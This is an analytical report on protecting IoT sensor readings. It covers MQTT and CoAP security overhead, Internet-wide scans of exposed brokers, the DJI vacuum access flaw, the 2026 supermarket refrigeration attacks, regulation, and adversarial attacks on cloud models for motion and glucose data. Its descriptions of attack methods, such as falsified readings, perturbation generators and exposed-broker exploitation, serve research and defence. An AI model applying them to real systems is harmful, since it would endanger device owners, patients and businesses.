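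Many popular brokers also went on delivering messages that a client had stored before losing its rights, according to *Security Suggestions on MQTT Authorization*, which a security research group sent to the MQTT committee in 2019. MQTT lets a client leave a message for future subscribers, or one for the broker to publish if the client disconnects unexpectedly. A contractor who has lost access to the cold store might therefore still have a temperature reading waiting on the broker for delivery. Later work has made permissions more precise. The IETF's *MQTT-TLS Profile of ACE* (2023) standardises a way to combine authentication and authorisation over TLS. In the IETF's 2022 draft, a separate authorisation server issues each client a token with its rights to particular topics, and the client must also prove that it holds a matching key.

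None of this stops the broker from altering a reading, because the broker applies the access list and handles the reading unencrypted. A dishonest employee of the operator, or an intruder on the broker's machine, could change the reading from 12.0 to 4.0 and forward it over a valid TLS connection.

End-to-end authentication removes that possibility. If a proxy changes an OSCORE message, the tag becomes invalid and the application rejects the message. The proxy can still drop or delay messages, but the service will detect the gap if readings are due every five minutes. However, because the sensor and the application share a key, the application's operator could forge a reading from the sensor. That matters if the warehouse and its customer later disagree about whether the food stayed cold. A digital signature solves this problem, since only the sensor holds the signing key, but it takes more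 computation and makes each message longer.

### Whether small devices can afford protection

Laghari and colleagues say that many existing security solutions do not suit IoT devices. Sousa and colleagues warn that TLS may be too heavy for extremely constrained devices and recommend encryption and authentication tags inside the messages instead. Neither group supports its claim with a measurement of a small device, and Sousa and colleagues did not test any of the defences they recommend.

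Shelby and colleagues estimate that DTLS adds about 13 bytes to each CoAP packet, plus 8 for a number used in encryption and 8 for the authentication tag with one common cipher, making 29 in all. A nine-byte reply therefore grows to 38 bytes, about four times its original length, but still fits easily into the 127-byte frame of a typical short-range sensor radio. For a sensor that reports every five minutes, or 288 times a day, DTLS adds 8,352 bytes a day, which take 3.3 seconds to transmit at 20 kilobits per second.

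To set up the connection, the two sides exchange several messages and usually perform public-key calculations, which take far longer on a small processor than encrypting a reading. Designers can spread this work over many readings. Shelby and colleagues advise keeping a DTLS connection open as long as possible, and OASIS recommends TLS session resumption, which lets a returning device skip part of the setup. An IETF draft edited by Tschofenig notes that internet protocols can be difficult to fit into constrained devices, and describes how to configure TLS and DTLS for them.

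Recent tests of MQTT provide less evidence about small devices than their titles suggest. Derkach and colleagues ran their broker on a virtual machine, where flooding it with traffic used 87.59% of its allocated processor capacity and all its memory. The same attack used 1.55% of the processor when the broker required passwords and 5.49% when it required TLS and client certificates. Protection can therefore save resources on a server, but these figures measure the broker's work in turning attackers away, not the resources TLS uses on a sensor. For evidence about sensors, Derkach and colleagues cite a separate study that measured processor use, delay, power and throughput with TLS 1.3 on constrained hardware and found secure MQTT feasible despite the overhead.

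*Experimental Evaluation of MQTT Authentication Mechanisms* also reports that certificates were less reliable than passwords. Valid passwords worked in 95 of 100 attempts and valid certificates in 88, while the broker rejected all 100 attempts with invalid certificates. The study attributes the lower success rate of certificates to TLS setup delays and stricter checks. However, the researchers used two PCs on a local network, where a valid certificate should almost never fail, so a configuration problem is a more likely explanation. The paper's tables are also inconsistent, since one lists 95 successes and five failures for passwords and another lists 100 successes and five failures. The result is poor evidence that stronger authentication makes small devices unreliable.

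Encryption is becoming less demanding for small devices. In 2019 OASIS observed that embedded processors commonly lacked hardware for AES, the most widely used cipher, and that ChaCha20 ran much faster than AES in software. Chips for Bluetooth Low Energy or LoRaWAN need AES for those radio protocols, so many of today's sensors can already run it efficiently. In August 2025, NIST published a standard for devices on which AES is too demanding, such as radio-frequency tags and medical implants. It is based on Ascon, a family of algorithms that European cryptographers proposed in 2014. One of its algorithms encrypts and authenticates a message in a single pass, using a 128-bit key and a working state of only 40 bytes. AES in the mode common on small devices has to process each block of data twice, once to encrypt it and once to compute the authentication tag.

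Ascon saves computation and memory but no transmission time, because its full tag is 16 bytes long, twice the length of the DTLS tag above. It also can't establish a shared secret between two devices, so they still need keys installed in advance or a public-key exchange. Sensors with a key installed at the factory benefit most from it.

Overhead is therefore a strong argument against security protocols only for the smallest devices and the shortest messages. In its 2014 classification, the IETF defined a class below the 10 KiB devices and expected most devices in it to need a gateway to communicate securely over the internet. An 11-byte LoRaWAN message has no room for the 29 bytes that DTLS adds, which is one reason LoRaWAN has its own compact protection. A watch, a phone, a mains-powered thermometer or a sensor that reports every few minutes can usually support authenticated messages.

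Managing keys is often harder than the cryptographic calculations. Each sensor needs its own key, and someone has to install it, record which device has it and replace it if it leaks. Shelby and colleagues describe collecting device identifiers during installation by reading a barcode on each device, which is manageable in one warehouse but would be tedious across a thousand. Giving every sensor the same key would be easier, but Shelby and colleagues point out that a key shared by more than two devices proves only that a message came from a member of the group. An attacker who extracted the shared key from one thermometer could forge readings from every cold store in the company.

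## How deployed sensing systems are in fact protected

MQTT and CoAP leave most of their protection to whoever sets up the server, so the standards do not show how well real readings are protected. Researchers study this with Internet-wide scans, which contact very large numbers of public addresses and record which ones answer in an IoT protocol, whether they require a password and whether they encrypt the connection. The scans miss brokers behind a company's firewall, so the results describe only servers exposed to the internet.

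### Three scans

In *Large-Scale Security Analysis of Real-World Backend Deployments Speaking IoT-Focused Protocols*, Tagliaro, Komsic and colleagues (2024) used a commercial index of internet-connected machines that, in July 2022, listed about 900,000 servers for MQTT, CoAP and XMPP, a messaging protocol that some IoT products use. Between August and November, the researchers contacted all of them without a password, and 337,464 responded.

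Of these, 31,847 (9.44%) exposed information. Nearly all were MQTT brokers that sent the researchers messages during 40 seconds of listening. The researchers kept only the topic names and the brokers' status reports, such as the software version. A program that sorted the topic names by meaning put about 41% of them in categories typical of IoT, most often sensors and updates. The 9.44% therefore includes both brokers that revealed an old software version and brokers that exposed data from someone's home.

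One exposed system that Tagliaro and colleagues examined separately was a wearable heart and lung monitor. Its broker let anyone connect, and its messages contained each user's name, age, heart rate, breathing rate and exact location. After the researchers reported this in May 2023, the developers began moving to a managed service, but they left the old broker running for customers who had not updated the app. Another system, a dongle that adds smart features to ordinary cars, revealed each car's type and position and whether its alarm was on. Its manufacturer never replied to the researchers.

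The study's most alarming figure is that 30.38% of CoAP servers were open to denial of service, but nearly all of these could be used to flood others and were not at risk themselves. An attacker can send such a server a short request with a forged return address, and the server sends the victim a reply that is on average 2.4 times as long. Only 212 servers, or 0.25%, had the flaw that would let an attacker crash the server itself. About 95% of the servers that could flood others were in Russia, and their flaw belongs to one brand of home router, so the 30.38% mostly reflects Russian routers and is little evidence about sensors.

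Few operators fixed their vulnerable MQTT brokers. When the researchers rechecked about 29,000 of these brokers a year later, 46% had gone offline or changed address, and only 314, about 1%, had become safe. They then sent 2,132 emails to operators. About 700 were undeliverable, and 11 operators replied that they had fixed the problem.

In *Unauthenticated Message Queues are a Problem*, an undated study with charts from January 2026, the internet-scanning company Censys counted over 650,000 machines running MQTT. More than 480,000 of them accepted a connection without a password, and 407,000 let a stranger subscribe to topics. Censys then subscribed and waited up to a minute for a message, but only 28,595 machines sent one. Many of the messages were harmless, such as weather readings, but others contained links to security-camera streams and what appeared to be login data.

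The third scan covers IPv6, the newer addressing system, which has too many addresses to try them all. Dahlmanns, Heidenreich and colleagues (2024), in *Unconsidered Installations*, therefore used lists of active addresses and software that predicts others. They found 6,658 IoT servers across four protocols, compared with 807,230 in a full scan of the older IPv4 system. TLS use was 6.2% on IPv6 and 6.3% on IPv4, although they had expected newer installations to be safer.

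| | Tagliaro and colleagues | Censys | Dahlmanns and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 251,382 MQTT, 85,957 CoAP, 125 XMPP | Over 650,000 MQTT | 6,658 on IPv6; 807,230 on IPv4 |
| Open to strangers | 28,830 MQTT brokers sent messages | About 74% accepted a connection; 28,595 sent messages | 39% on IPv6 and 48% on IPv4 lacked access control |
| TLS | 0.16% of about 55,000 tested | Not measured | 6.2% on IPv6; 6.3% on IPv4 |
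| Tested writing | No | No | No |

Dahlmanns and colleagues report in the body of their paper that 39% of IPv6 servers lack access control. The abstract gives 39% as the share that have it, which must be a mistake, because the researchers counted 2,680 servers that let anyone connect, or 40% of the total.

### Why the figures disagree

The two figures for TLS differ by a factor of about 40. The lower one, 0.16%, covers only part of the 337,464 servers. Tagliaro and colleagues tested a random sample of MQTT brokers and all the XMPP servers. They reached about 55,000 machines and found 86 that used TLS, 73 of them MQTT brokers.

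The most likely reason for the gap is how each group found its servers. MQTT and related protocols use one network port for ordinary connections and another for encrypted ones. Dahlmanns and colleagues scanned both ports and counted a server that offered both as using TLS. Tagliaro and colleagues took the servers that the commercial index listed under each protocol's name, and an index can more easily identify a server that answers in plain text. Their sample suggests that the full list included about 300 MQTT brokers with TLS, but Dahlmanns and colleagues found 12,759 on the encrypted port alone, so the index evidently missed most of them.

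The higher figure is also biased. More than half of the encrypted IPv4 servers (28,359 of roughly 51,000) used AMQP, a messaging protocol that mostly connects back-end servers. Sensors rarely use it, so probably fewer than 6% of the brokers that sensors contact use TLS. Neither study supports a precise rate, but both put it well below one in ten.

Servers that use TLS often use it badly. Of the 86 that Tagliaro and colleagues found, 61 accepted a version of the protocol that the IETF has withdrawn, and 26 of 85 certificates named a different machine from the one presenting them. A device that checked certificates strictly would refuse those 26 servers, so the devices that connect to them probably either don't check certificates or accept only one stored in advance.

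Censys's country figures are inconsistent with its world totals. Its figures for South Korea, China and the United States add up to 536,601 machines that accepted a connection, more than the roughly 480,000 it gives for the world. It lists 429,084 machines that allowed subscriptions in South Korea alone, but 407,000 worldwide. Censys doesn't explain the discrepancy. The country figures may come from a different day's scan or count some machines twice. The totals are reliable only as rough magnitudes.

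South Korea also distorts the worldwide percentages. It supplies about two-thirds of the MQTT machines in the Censys scan and 65% of those in the index that Tagliaro and colleagues used more than three years earlier. Nearly all of the Korean machines accept anonymous connections, whereas in China and the United States together, about 55% accepted a connection and 24% allowed a subscription. At least 93% of the open Korean machines must have sent nothing during the minute of listening, since only 28,595 machines worldwide sent anything. A single product or internet provider could account for this group, as with the Russian routers, but neither study identifies one.

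The scans agree much better on how many brokers send messages to strangers. Tagliaro and colleagues counted 28,830 in 2022, and Censys counted 28,595 about three years later. The match is partly luck, because the earlier figure includes brokers that sent only reports about their own status. Still, tens of thousands is a better estimate of the active problem than several hundred thousand.

Counting servers also gives every broker equal weight, however many devices depend on it. The brokers in the 2022 scan had 11.7 connected clients on average, but one had 33,134. That broker ran software from 2017 with known flaws in its access checks.

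Tagliaro and colleagues left out HTTP, the protocol used for web traffic, because a scanner can't easily tell an IoT server from any other website. In more than 4,000 phone apps that accompany IoT devices, they found fewer than 100 servers using the three protocols they studied. Their results therefore cover little of the traffic between a watch's phone app and its maker's server.

### Permission to read and permission to write

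To falsify a reading, an attacker has to publish a message, and none of the three scans tested whether a stranger could. Censys stresses that an MQTT server may let anyone subscribe to a topic while restricting who may publish to it. The 407,000 machines that allowed subscriptions are therefore evidence about confidentiality. Some of them might also let strangers alter readings, but the scans did not measure how many.

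Researchers avoid sending test messages to strangers' brokers because a message might open a valve or trigger an alarm, and they would have no way of knowing beforehand. Tagliaro and colleagues dropped every test that could affect a server's operation. They did not try common default passwords, because repeated failures could lock out the real users and a successful login might be illegal in some countries. When listening, they used a setting that kept them from acknowledging messages meant for someone else.

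Censys began its study by reading message contents, but stopped because it found financial transactions, passwords and the locations of mobile devices. It redesigned the study to check mainly whether a server sent anything.

A broker with no access list lets anyone who can read messages also send them, so many of the brokers that sent messages to strangers would probably have accepted messages from them too. Tagliaro and colleagues assume this when they say an attacker could change the health data in the heart monitor's messages, but they only listened, and the broker might have rejected altered messages. Nobody has measured the share of exposed brokers on which a stranger could falsify a reading.

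### Seven thousand robot vacuums

A server that passes every test in these scans can still give one user access to other people's devices. In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new robot vacuum, a DJI Romo, with a game controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the security token that identified him as its owner. The servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could view their camera feeds, switch on their microphones and compile floor plans of strangers' homes. He reported the flaw to the technology site The Verge and did not exploit it.

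DJI encrypted the connections and required a valid token, but its MQTT broker had no topic-level access control. Once the broker had authenticated Azdoufal as a customer, it did not check which vacuums were his. A scanner that looked only for encryption and a login would have counted this server as well protected.

DJI described the fault as a failure to check permissions on its servers. The company said it had found the problem in an internal review in late January and fixed it with two automatic updates in February. It also said unauthorised access had been extremely rare. Because the fault was on the servers, owners did not have to do anything.

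The AI assistant shortened the reverse engineering, which would otherwise have required someone who could analyze an unfamiliar protocol. Lichtenberg argues that such tools let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit flaws. That seems right, although Azdoufal is a software engineer, and other people's vacuums had no protection for the assistant to defeat. These tools most threaten manufacturers who rely on the obscurity of their protocols. A correct access list would have stopped Azdoufal no matter how easily he learned the protocol.

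Switching on a microphone requires sending a command, so he could do more than read data. He did not try to send false sensor data while posing as another vacuum, and it is unknown whether the broker would have accepted it.

The company Nexx, like DJI, gave any customer the means to reach all the others. Tagliaro and colleagues report that the researcher Sam Sabetan found more than 40,000 Nexx garage doors exposed because a single password protected every customer's data. An attacker could have opened any of them from anywhere.

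Renting a cloud platform helps only partly. Tagliaro and colleagues found 125 MQTT brokers managed by Amazon, and none accepted their connection. But 71% of the MQTT brokers that customers had set up on Amazon's machines had at least one of the weaknesses in the study, compared with 10% of brokers outside the large cloud providers. This comparison overstates the difference because the second group includes the many silent brokers in South Korea. Customers may also get poor advice. An earlier study by Jia and colleagues, cited by Tagliaro and colleagues, found that 26 of the 38 best practices in Amazon's guide for IoT developers introduced vulnerabilities.

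### Refrigerators and fuel tanks

In early October 2026, intruders attacked the refrigeration of hundreds of French shops overnight. According to ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, they used flaws in monitoring systems for refrigeration controllers made by Danfoss, Copeland and Dixell, whose management pages were open to the internet (Zorz, 2026, *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*).

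A second wave of attacks on supermarket fridges began around midnight on Sunday 1 November. gHale (2026), in *Refrigeration Targeted in Attacks, Feds Issue Warning*, lists affected shops in Belgium, Estonia, Ireland, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden, and Kovacs (2026), in *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return*, puts the number at more than 100. In the same week, someone tampered with the cooling controls at three French blood banks. Matishak (2026), in *Harden cooling systems now, feds warn critical infrastructure operators amid attacks*, says it is unclear whether the same people were responsible.

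The attackers switched the freezers to defrosting, a routine function that periodically warms the evaporator to melt built-up ice, and left them in that mode. Freezers in a Stockholm shop reached 50 °C. Move the Needle's *Supermarket fridge cyberattacks expose refrigeration security risks* (2026) adds that a butcher near Antwerp lost an estimated €15,000 worth of meat, and that someone changed the set temperature at a Dutch frozen-food store from −20 °C to −10 °C.

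The sensors kept working in at least some of these shops. In Ireland, monitoring systems raised the alarm at 13 SuperValu stores, and staff removed chilled and frozen food from the shelves. The intruders had changed the equipment's settings but not the sensor readings, so the rising temperatures revealed the attack. Authenticating every reading from sensor to server would not have prevented the damage, because the harmful commands arrived by another path.

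An intruder could do more harm by also hiding the temperature. The US government warned on 5 November that attackers can stop operators from seeing current temperatures, according to IntelFusions' *US agencies warn hackers target refrigeration controllers* (2026). Food & Drink Business reports that the security firm Claroty found flaws in widely used Danfoss and Copeland controllers that would let an attacker manipulate the cooling while the system continued to report normal temperatures. Both manufacturers have released corrected firmware. Nobody has reported that the supermarket intruders used this technique. Encryption and signatures don't help once the attacker controls the sending device, but a separate thermometer with its own connection would reveal the attack.

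Patching has been slow, and sometimes impossible. Zorz quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that many of the affected units have reached the end of their supported life and have no patch. A Belgian refrigeration company said that a thorough repair needs physical changes to the units as well as new software. Most of its customers had moved to a secure connection after the French attack. At the Swedish chain Ica, only a few shops were affected, all with connections outside the company's central network. Keeping the controllers off the open internet seems to have protected more shops than any software update.

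Attackers have also falsified readings in the field. Automatic tank gauges measure the fuel in storage tanks, for example at petrol stations. *CISA, Partners Release Fact Sheet on Securing Automatic Tank Gauge Systems* describes intruders who broke into internet-exposed gauges in the United States and manipulated their readings. The government has not attributed the attacks to anyone. This tampering is more troubling than the supermarket attacks because operators rely mainly on the compromised gauges for information.

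None of these intruders fooled a trained model. A refrigeration controller compares a temperature with a set value and a tank gauge reports a level, so neither uses one. In the closest known cases, people presented false faces to ID.me's checks. No public report describes anyone altering sensor data in transit to make a model misjudge it.

### What the rules require

Governments have begun to require some of the missing protections. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It also covers the manufacturer's remote servers if the product needs them to work, so a fault like DJI's falls within its scope.

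The Act, which applies in stages, entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning of it. This duty covers products already on sale and began less than a month before the attack on French supermarkets. The reports go to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, so the public cannot easily tell whether manufacturers comply.

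The main requirements of the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027. New products must then have secure default settings, keep out unauthorised users, and protect data, commands and settings against unauthorised changes. Manufacturers must supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. For the most serious breaches, they can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

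These requirements will not cover much of the equipment in the cases above. Products sold before December 2027 must comply only if someone substantially modifies them later, so an old freezer controller can stay in service unchanged. The Act's duties fall on manufacturers, importers and distributors, so a shop that leaves a controller exposed does not breach it. Medical devices are exempt because they have their own regulations, which may cover the heart and lung monitor.

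Since August 2025, the EU has allowed wireless devices that connect to the internet to go on sale only if they protect networks and personal data. Since April 2024, the United Kingdom has banned default passwords shared by a whole product line in consumer devices and required manufacturers to state how long they will provide security updates.

The United States relies more on guidance. In 2020 NIST published a baseline for IoT devices that calls for unique device identities, controlled access, data protection and secure updates. The baseline is voluntary for manufacturers, but federal agencies generally cannot buy devices that would prevent them from meeting NIST's standards. In 2025 NIST began revising its guidance for manufacturers to address whole products, including the apps and servers that a device depends on. This matters in cases like that of the vacuum, where the device itself was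 not at fault.

These rules mainly address tampering by outsiders. The Cyber Resilience Act requires protection against changes that the user has not authorised, so it does not clearly cover an owner who falsifies readings from their own watch or meter. The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering this case, because it requires high-risk AI systems to resist poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model. But its high-risk category for biometrics excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a lock that recognises its owner's walk.

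## Altering readings so that a cloud model misjudges them

The intruders who falsified fuel-tank gauge readings only had to supply a wrong number, because the operators had little else to go by. A model that interprets hundreds of readings together is harder to mislead. Nearly all the evidence on how to mislead such a model through its readings comes from experiments on stored recordings.

### Replacing a reading or reshaping it

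Crude falsification replaces the reading with an invented value or a genuine one from another time. The attacker needs write access somewhere between the sensor and the model, and must know which values lead to the decision they want. Any value below 8 °C would avoid triggering the cold store's alarm, but to open the gait lock the attacker would have to replay a recording of the owner's walk.

Alternatively, the attacker can keep the real readings and add a small perturbation, the $\delta$ of the evasion formula, calculated to change the model's answer. This too requires write access, and the attacker also needs a way to learn how the model responds (its weights, its answers or a surrogate) and enough time to calculate the perturbation before the readings are due. The extra work is worthwhile only if the service checks its readings or the attacker cannot guess a suitable false value.

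### An attack on motion data

Chathoth and Lee tested shaped perturbations on the kind of data a watch sends to the cloud, using three existing datasets of accelerometer and gyroscope recordings. Their paper appeared at an IEEE conference in 2024 and online in November 2025. The gait dataset covers 118 people, and its model decides whether two recordings come from the same person. The other two, MotionSense (24 people) and UCI (30 people), come from smartphones, and their models recognise six activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs.

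The attacker trains a second neural network, the generator, which takes a window of readings and produces a change for that window. During training, the attacker adds the change to the readings, gets the classifier's output, and adjusts the generator to fool the classifier more often with smaller changes. Since every window gets a different change, a defender cannot detect the attack by searching for one fixed pattern.

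The table gives the attack success rate for each method, with the average percentage change to the readings in brackets.

| Method | Gait | MotionSense | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise between −1 and 1 | 0.07 (83%) | 0.20 (28%) | 0.67 (112%) |
| Fixed shift of 1 | 0.39 (104%) | 0.72 (50%) | 0.67 (472%) |
| Fixed shift of 5 | 0.84 (289%) | 0.81 (260%) | 0.72 (1,700%) |
| Some readings set to zero | 0.14 (123%) | 0.03 (77%) | 0.02 (84%) |
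| Trained generator | 0.91 (12%) | 0.98 (17%) | 0.97 (26%) |

The generator clearly beats the alternatives, but they are weak baselines because none of them uses any information about the classifier. Chathoth and Lee did not compare the generator with established evasion methods, such as estimating gradients from queries or using a surrogate, so the table doesn't show whether it improves on them. They also count any misclassified window as a success, although the attacker wants one particular label.

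In the main experiments, the attacker trained the generator on 70% of the classifier's own training data. An outsider would rarely have those recordings, so Chathoth and Lee repeated the test with separate data for the attacker. Activity recognition remained easy to fool, with a success rate of 0.98 on both activity datasets when the attacker had 70% of all the data. With 10%, the rate was 0.95 on MotionSense and 0.96 on UCI. Gait recognition was much harder to fool, and success fell from 0.81 to 0.54 as the attacker's share shrank from 70% to 10%.

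The gait result mixes the effect of the attacker having less data with the effect of the classifier being better trained. A fifth of the data was always set aside for testing, so the classifier trained on 10% when the attacker had 70%, and on 70% when the attacker had 10%. A commercial gait model would have plenty of training data, so the lower figure is more relevant.

The changes were also larger with separate data. They averaged 0.56 to 0.74 in the sensor's units on UCI, compared with 0.09 in the main results, and 0.53 to 0.77 on MotionSense, compared with 0.08. Chathoth and Lee regarded the random noise in the table, which averaged 0.5, as a large change on UCI. Their claim that the attack needs only minimal changes therefore holds only when the attacker has the classifier's training data.

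The researchers assumed, but did not demonstrate, that the attacker could intercept the signal. They altered windows already cut from stored recordings, without using a watch or a network. If a service cut its own overlapping windows from a continuous stream, each altered reading would appear at different positions in several windows, and a change calculated for one window might fail in the next. It is also unclear whether the gait generator altered only the new walk or also the owner's stored recording, which a thief with the watch could not reach.

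### Whether it is a black-box backdoor

Despite its name, the "black-box backdoor" is an evasion attack, because the attacker never alters the classifier. It also doesn't fit Chathoth and Lee's own definition of a backdoor as something an attacker introduces during training.

Chathoth and Lee tried three defences against the attack and concluded that they are largely ineffective. One, activation clustering, looks for groups of unusual activity inside the network that would reveal a planted trigger. Another, pruning, sets some of the weights to zero, and in the UCI test it left the attack's success rate at 0.98. Both are standard remedies for planted backdoors, but nobody had planted one here, so their failure is weak evidence that the attack is hard to detect.

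Developers can defend against evasion with adversarial training, which means retraining the classifier on altered examples with the correct labels. The retrained gait classifier scored 94.12% on the original generator's data. The researchers then trained a new generator against the improved classifier, and it succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 91% before. A provider can thus protect itself against an attack it has already seen, but has to retrain whenever the attacker adapts.

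The term "black-box" raises a bigger problem. To improve the generator, the attacker has to know how the classifier's error depends on the generator's parameters $\theta_G$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_G} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y'}\cdot\frac{\partial y'}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial x'}{\partial \theta_G},$$

where $x'$ is the altered window, $y'$ the classifier's answer and $L$ the error that the attacker wants to reduce. The middle factor is the classifier's own gradient, which an attacker without the weights cannot calculate directly, least of all from the bare labels that the paper says its attacker sees.

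An outsider could estimate the gradient from many queries or compute it on a surrogate model, but Chathoth and Lee describe neither method. Their classifier and generator were both PyTorch models. PyTorch calculates gradients through every connected model unless the programmer prevents it, so the generator may have been trained with gradients computed through the classifier's weights. If so, the reported rates are for a white-box attacker.

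*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) describes an attack that alters the radio measurements from which Wi-Fi systems infer what people in a room are doing. The attacker has no information about the target model, so they calculate the gradient on a surrogate model and rely on the altered inputs to fool the target too.

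Learning from queries alone would also take many queries. Chathoth and Lee trained for 200 rounds. If each window needed one query per round, the main UCI experiment would have taken about a million queries, and the MotionSense experiment about 15 million. They report that 2% of the training data was enough for the activity recognisers, which for UCI would still mean about 29,000 queries. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, only about 16% of respondents set no limit on queries. Chathoth and Lee's study is good evidence that a well-informed attacker can exploit weaknesses in motion classifiers, but weak evidence about what a stranger with a customer account could do.

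### Controlling only some of the sensors

Many systems combine readings from several devices, and an attacker may control only a few of them. In an early study, *Adversarial Machine Learning based Partial-model Attack in IoT*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 devices that report to a fusion centre, a server that combines their readings into a yes-or-no decision. The attacker sees the centre's decisions but not how it reaches them, and trains a neural network to predict them from the controlled devices' readings alone. The attacker sends false readings only when this network is unsure, because the true readings are then probably near the line between yes and no, where a small change in the readings can alter the decision.

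An attacker controlling 8 of the 20 devices changed the decision 83% of the time when it acted only if confidence was below 0.7, and 72% of the time when the threshold was 0.75. These figures count only the rounds in which the attacker chose to act, which were the easiest ones. The sensor readings were simulated by drawing random numbers from two bell curves. The result showed that an attacker may not need a majority of the devices, but the success rates do not carry over to real systems.

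Later work has used data from real people and equipment. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) reviews industrial research, including a study by Zizzo and colleagues in which control over a subset of a plant's variables was enough to mislead an intrusion detector. Erba and colleagues added the restriction that realistic false readings must obey the physics of the process. For example, a tank cannot fill while its inlet valve is closed, so a false reading of a rising level may contradict the valve's reading.

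### False glucose readings

Connected diabetes systems are the best-studied case in which one false input could cause physical harm. People with type 1 diabetes take insulin to lower their blood glucose. A sensor on the body measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the readings to a phone app over Bluetooth. The app passes them to a cloud model that predicts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, and the app uses the prediction to suggest an insulin dose.

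Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, assumed an attacker who exploits a known Bluetooth weakness to change glucose readings. The attacker has also compromised the patient's phone and can see, but not change, the patient's meals and insulin doses. The researchers altered readings in a public dataset, which holds eight weeks of data from six people with type 1 diabetes, and did not carry out the Bluetooth attack or compromise a phone.

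They also had to replace the commercial model, because the maker of Dreamed Advisor Pro, the app they had in mind, doesn't disclose how it works. They instead attacked a published research model, an LSTM, which is a type of neural network for sequences. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025), by an overlapping team, later listed reinforcement learning, a quite different technique, as the best guess for the same app. The attack results may therefore reveal little about that product.

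The attacker wants the model to predict high glucose when the patient's level is normal or low. The study defines high as above 125 mg/dL when fasting, or above 180 mg/dL two hours after a meal. A falsely high prediction makes the app recommend insulin the patient doesn't need. Their glucose then falls further, which can cause a coma or death.

The attack's success varied greatly between patients. It made the model falsely predict high glucose for 67.4% to 100% of normal fasting readings and 44.2% to 97.9% of normal readings after meals. The same error is more dangerous when glucose is actually low, and it occurred for 72.4% to 100% of low fasting readings and 28.0% to 100% of low readings after meals. Fasting patients were easier targets because the attacker didn't have to raise the reading as far. Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that some patients' richer histories gave the model a firmer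 basis for its predictions, but they did not test this.

This attack is close to crude falsification, although the researchers describe it as evasion. Their software could choose only values between 125 and 499 mg/dL for fasting patients, or between 180 and 499 after meals, so every altered reading already showed high glucose. A model that predicts high glucose from high readings is working correctly on false data, and an ordinary formula without machine learning would make the same mistake. More surprisingly, for one patient, more than half of the attempts after meals failed.

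Several facts limit what this experiment shows about the risk of an actual overdose. Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a glucose management system, and Mitra and colleagues noted in 2025 that the automated insulin pumps then on the market did not use machine learning. In the system the same group describes in later work, the patient also approves each dose before the pump delivers it. This protects patients who notice something wrong, but a false reading of 200 mg/dL looks ordinary to someone who often has real readings that high.

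The group has also tried to estimate how many other medical products could receive false readings. Mitra and colleagues report that 11 of 15 machine-learning devices were susceptible. They matched the devices with published weaknesses in the equipment that supplies their data and did not attack any of them. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, automated the matching with a language model and applied it to five products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. On average, 63.2% of the weaknesses it retrieved were relevant. The tool gives a designer a list of places to check but does not measure risk.

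### Detecting the false readings

An anomaly detector can screen readings before they reach the prediction model. It learns what genuine data look like and flags readings that differ too much from them. Designers judge it by recall (the share of attacks it catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct).

Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from the Good Ones*, found that a detector trained on all patients missed more attacks on people whose glucose was often high anyway. They therefore selected the training patients by risk. They simulated the attack on 12 people and scored each moment as

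$$R_t = S\,(y_t - f(x_t))^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the model's normal prediction and $f(x_t)$ its prediction under attack. The weight $S$ reflects how dangerous the error is. It is 64 when low glucose appears high, 32 when normal glucose appears high, and only 2 when normal glucose appears low. If an attack moves a prediction from 90 to 210 mg/dL, the score is 32 × 120², or 460,800. The researchers chose the weights themselves because they had no access to medical specialists, and they list this as a limitation.

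They then trained detectors only on the three patients whom the attack affected least. Compared with training on all 12, recall rose by 27.5% for kNN, which compares each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, and by 16.8% for a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around normal data. These are relative gains, not percentage points. Precision fell by 5% for kNN and rose by 7.5% for the SVM. The third detector, MAD-GAN, a neural network that follows several signals over time, caught every attack with either training set, so selecting patients only reduced the amount of training data it needed.

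The follow-up, *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), added two large hospital datasets, for predicting death and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and mixed simulated attacks into the training data. Average recall rose by 16.2% against a black-box attack and 3.93% against a simple white-box one. The largest gain was 89.8%, for the SVM on the mortality data. Across all the datasets, attacks and detectors, the new training raised recall for the patients most vulnerable to attack from 0.65 to 0.71, so the detectors still missed nearly three in ten attacks on them.

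False alarms are the bigger practical problem. The researchers set most of the detectors' thresholds at the median score of the training data, so a detector trained only on genuine readings will flag about half of all similar readings. For a sensor that reports every five minutes, that would be about 144 alarms a day. They justify this threshold on the grounds that half of the data in their own method consists of attacks, but it makes the detector trained only on genuine readings a poor benchmark. Under the white-box attack, the SVM's precision was about 0.54 with either kind of training, while kNN's fell from 0.60 to 0.39. Attacks would be very rare in everyday use, so nearly all of the alarms would be false.

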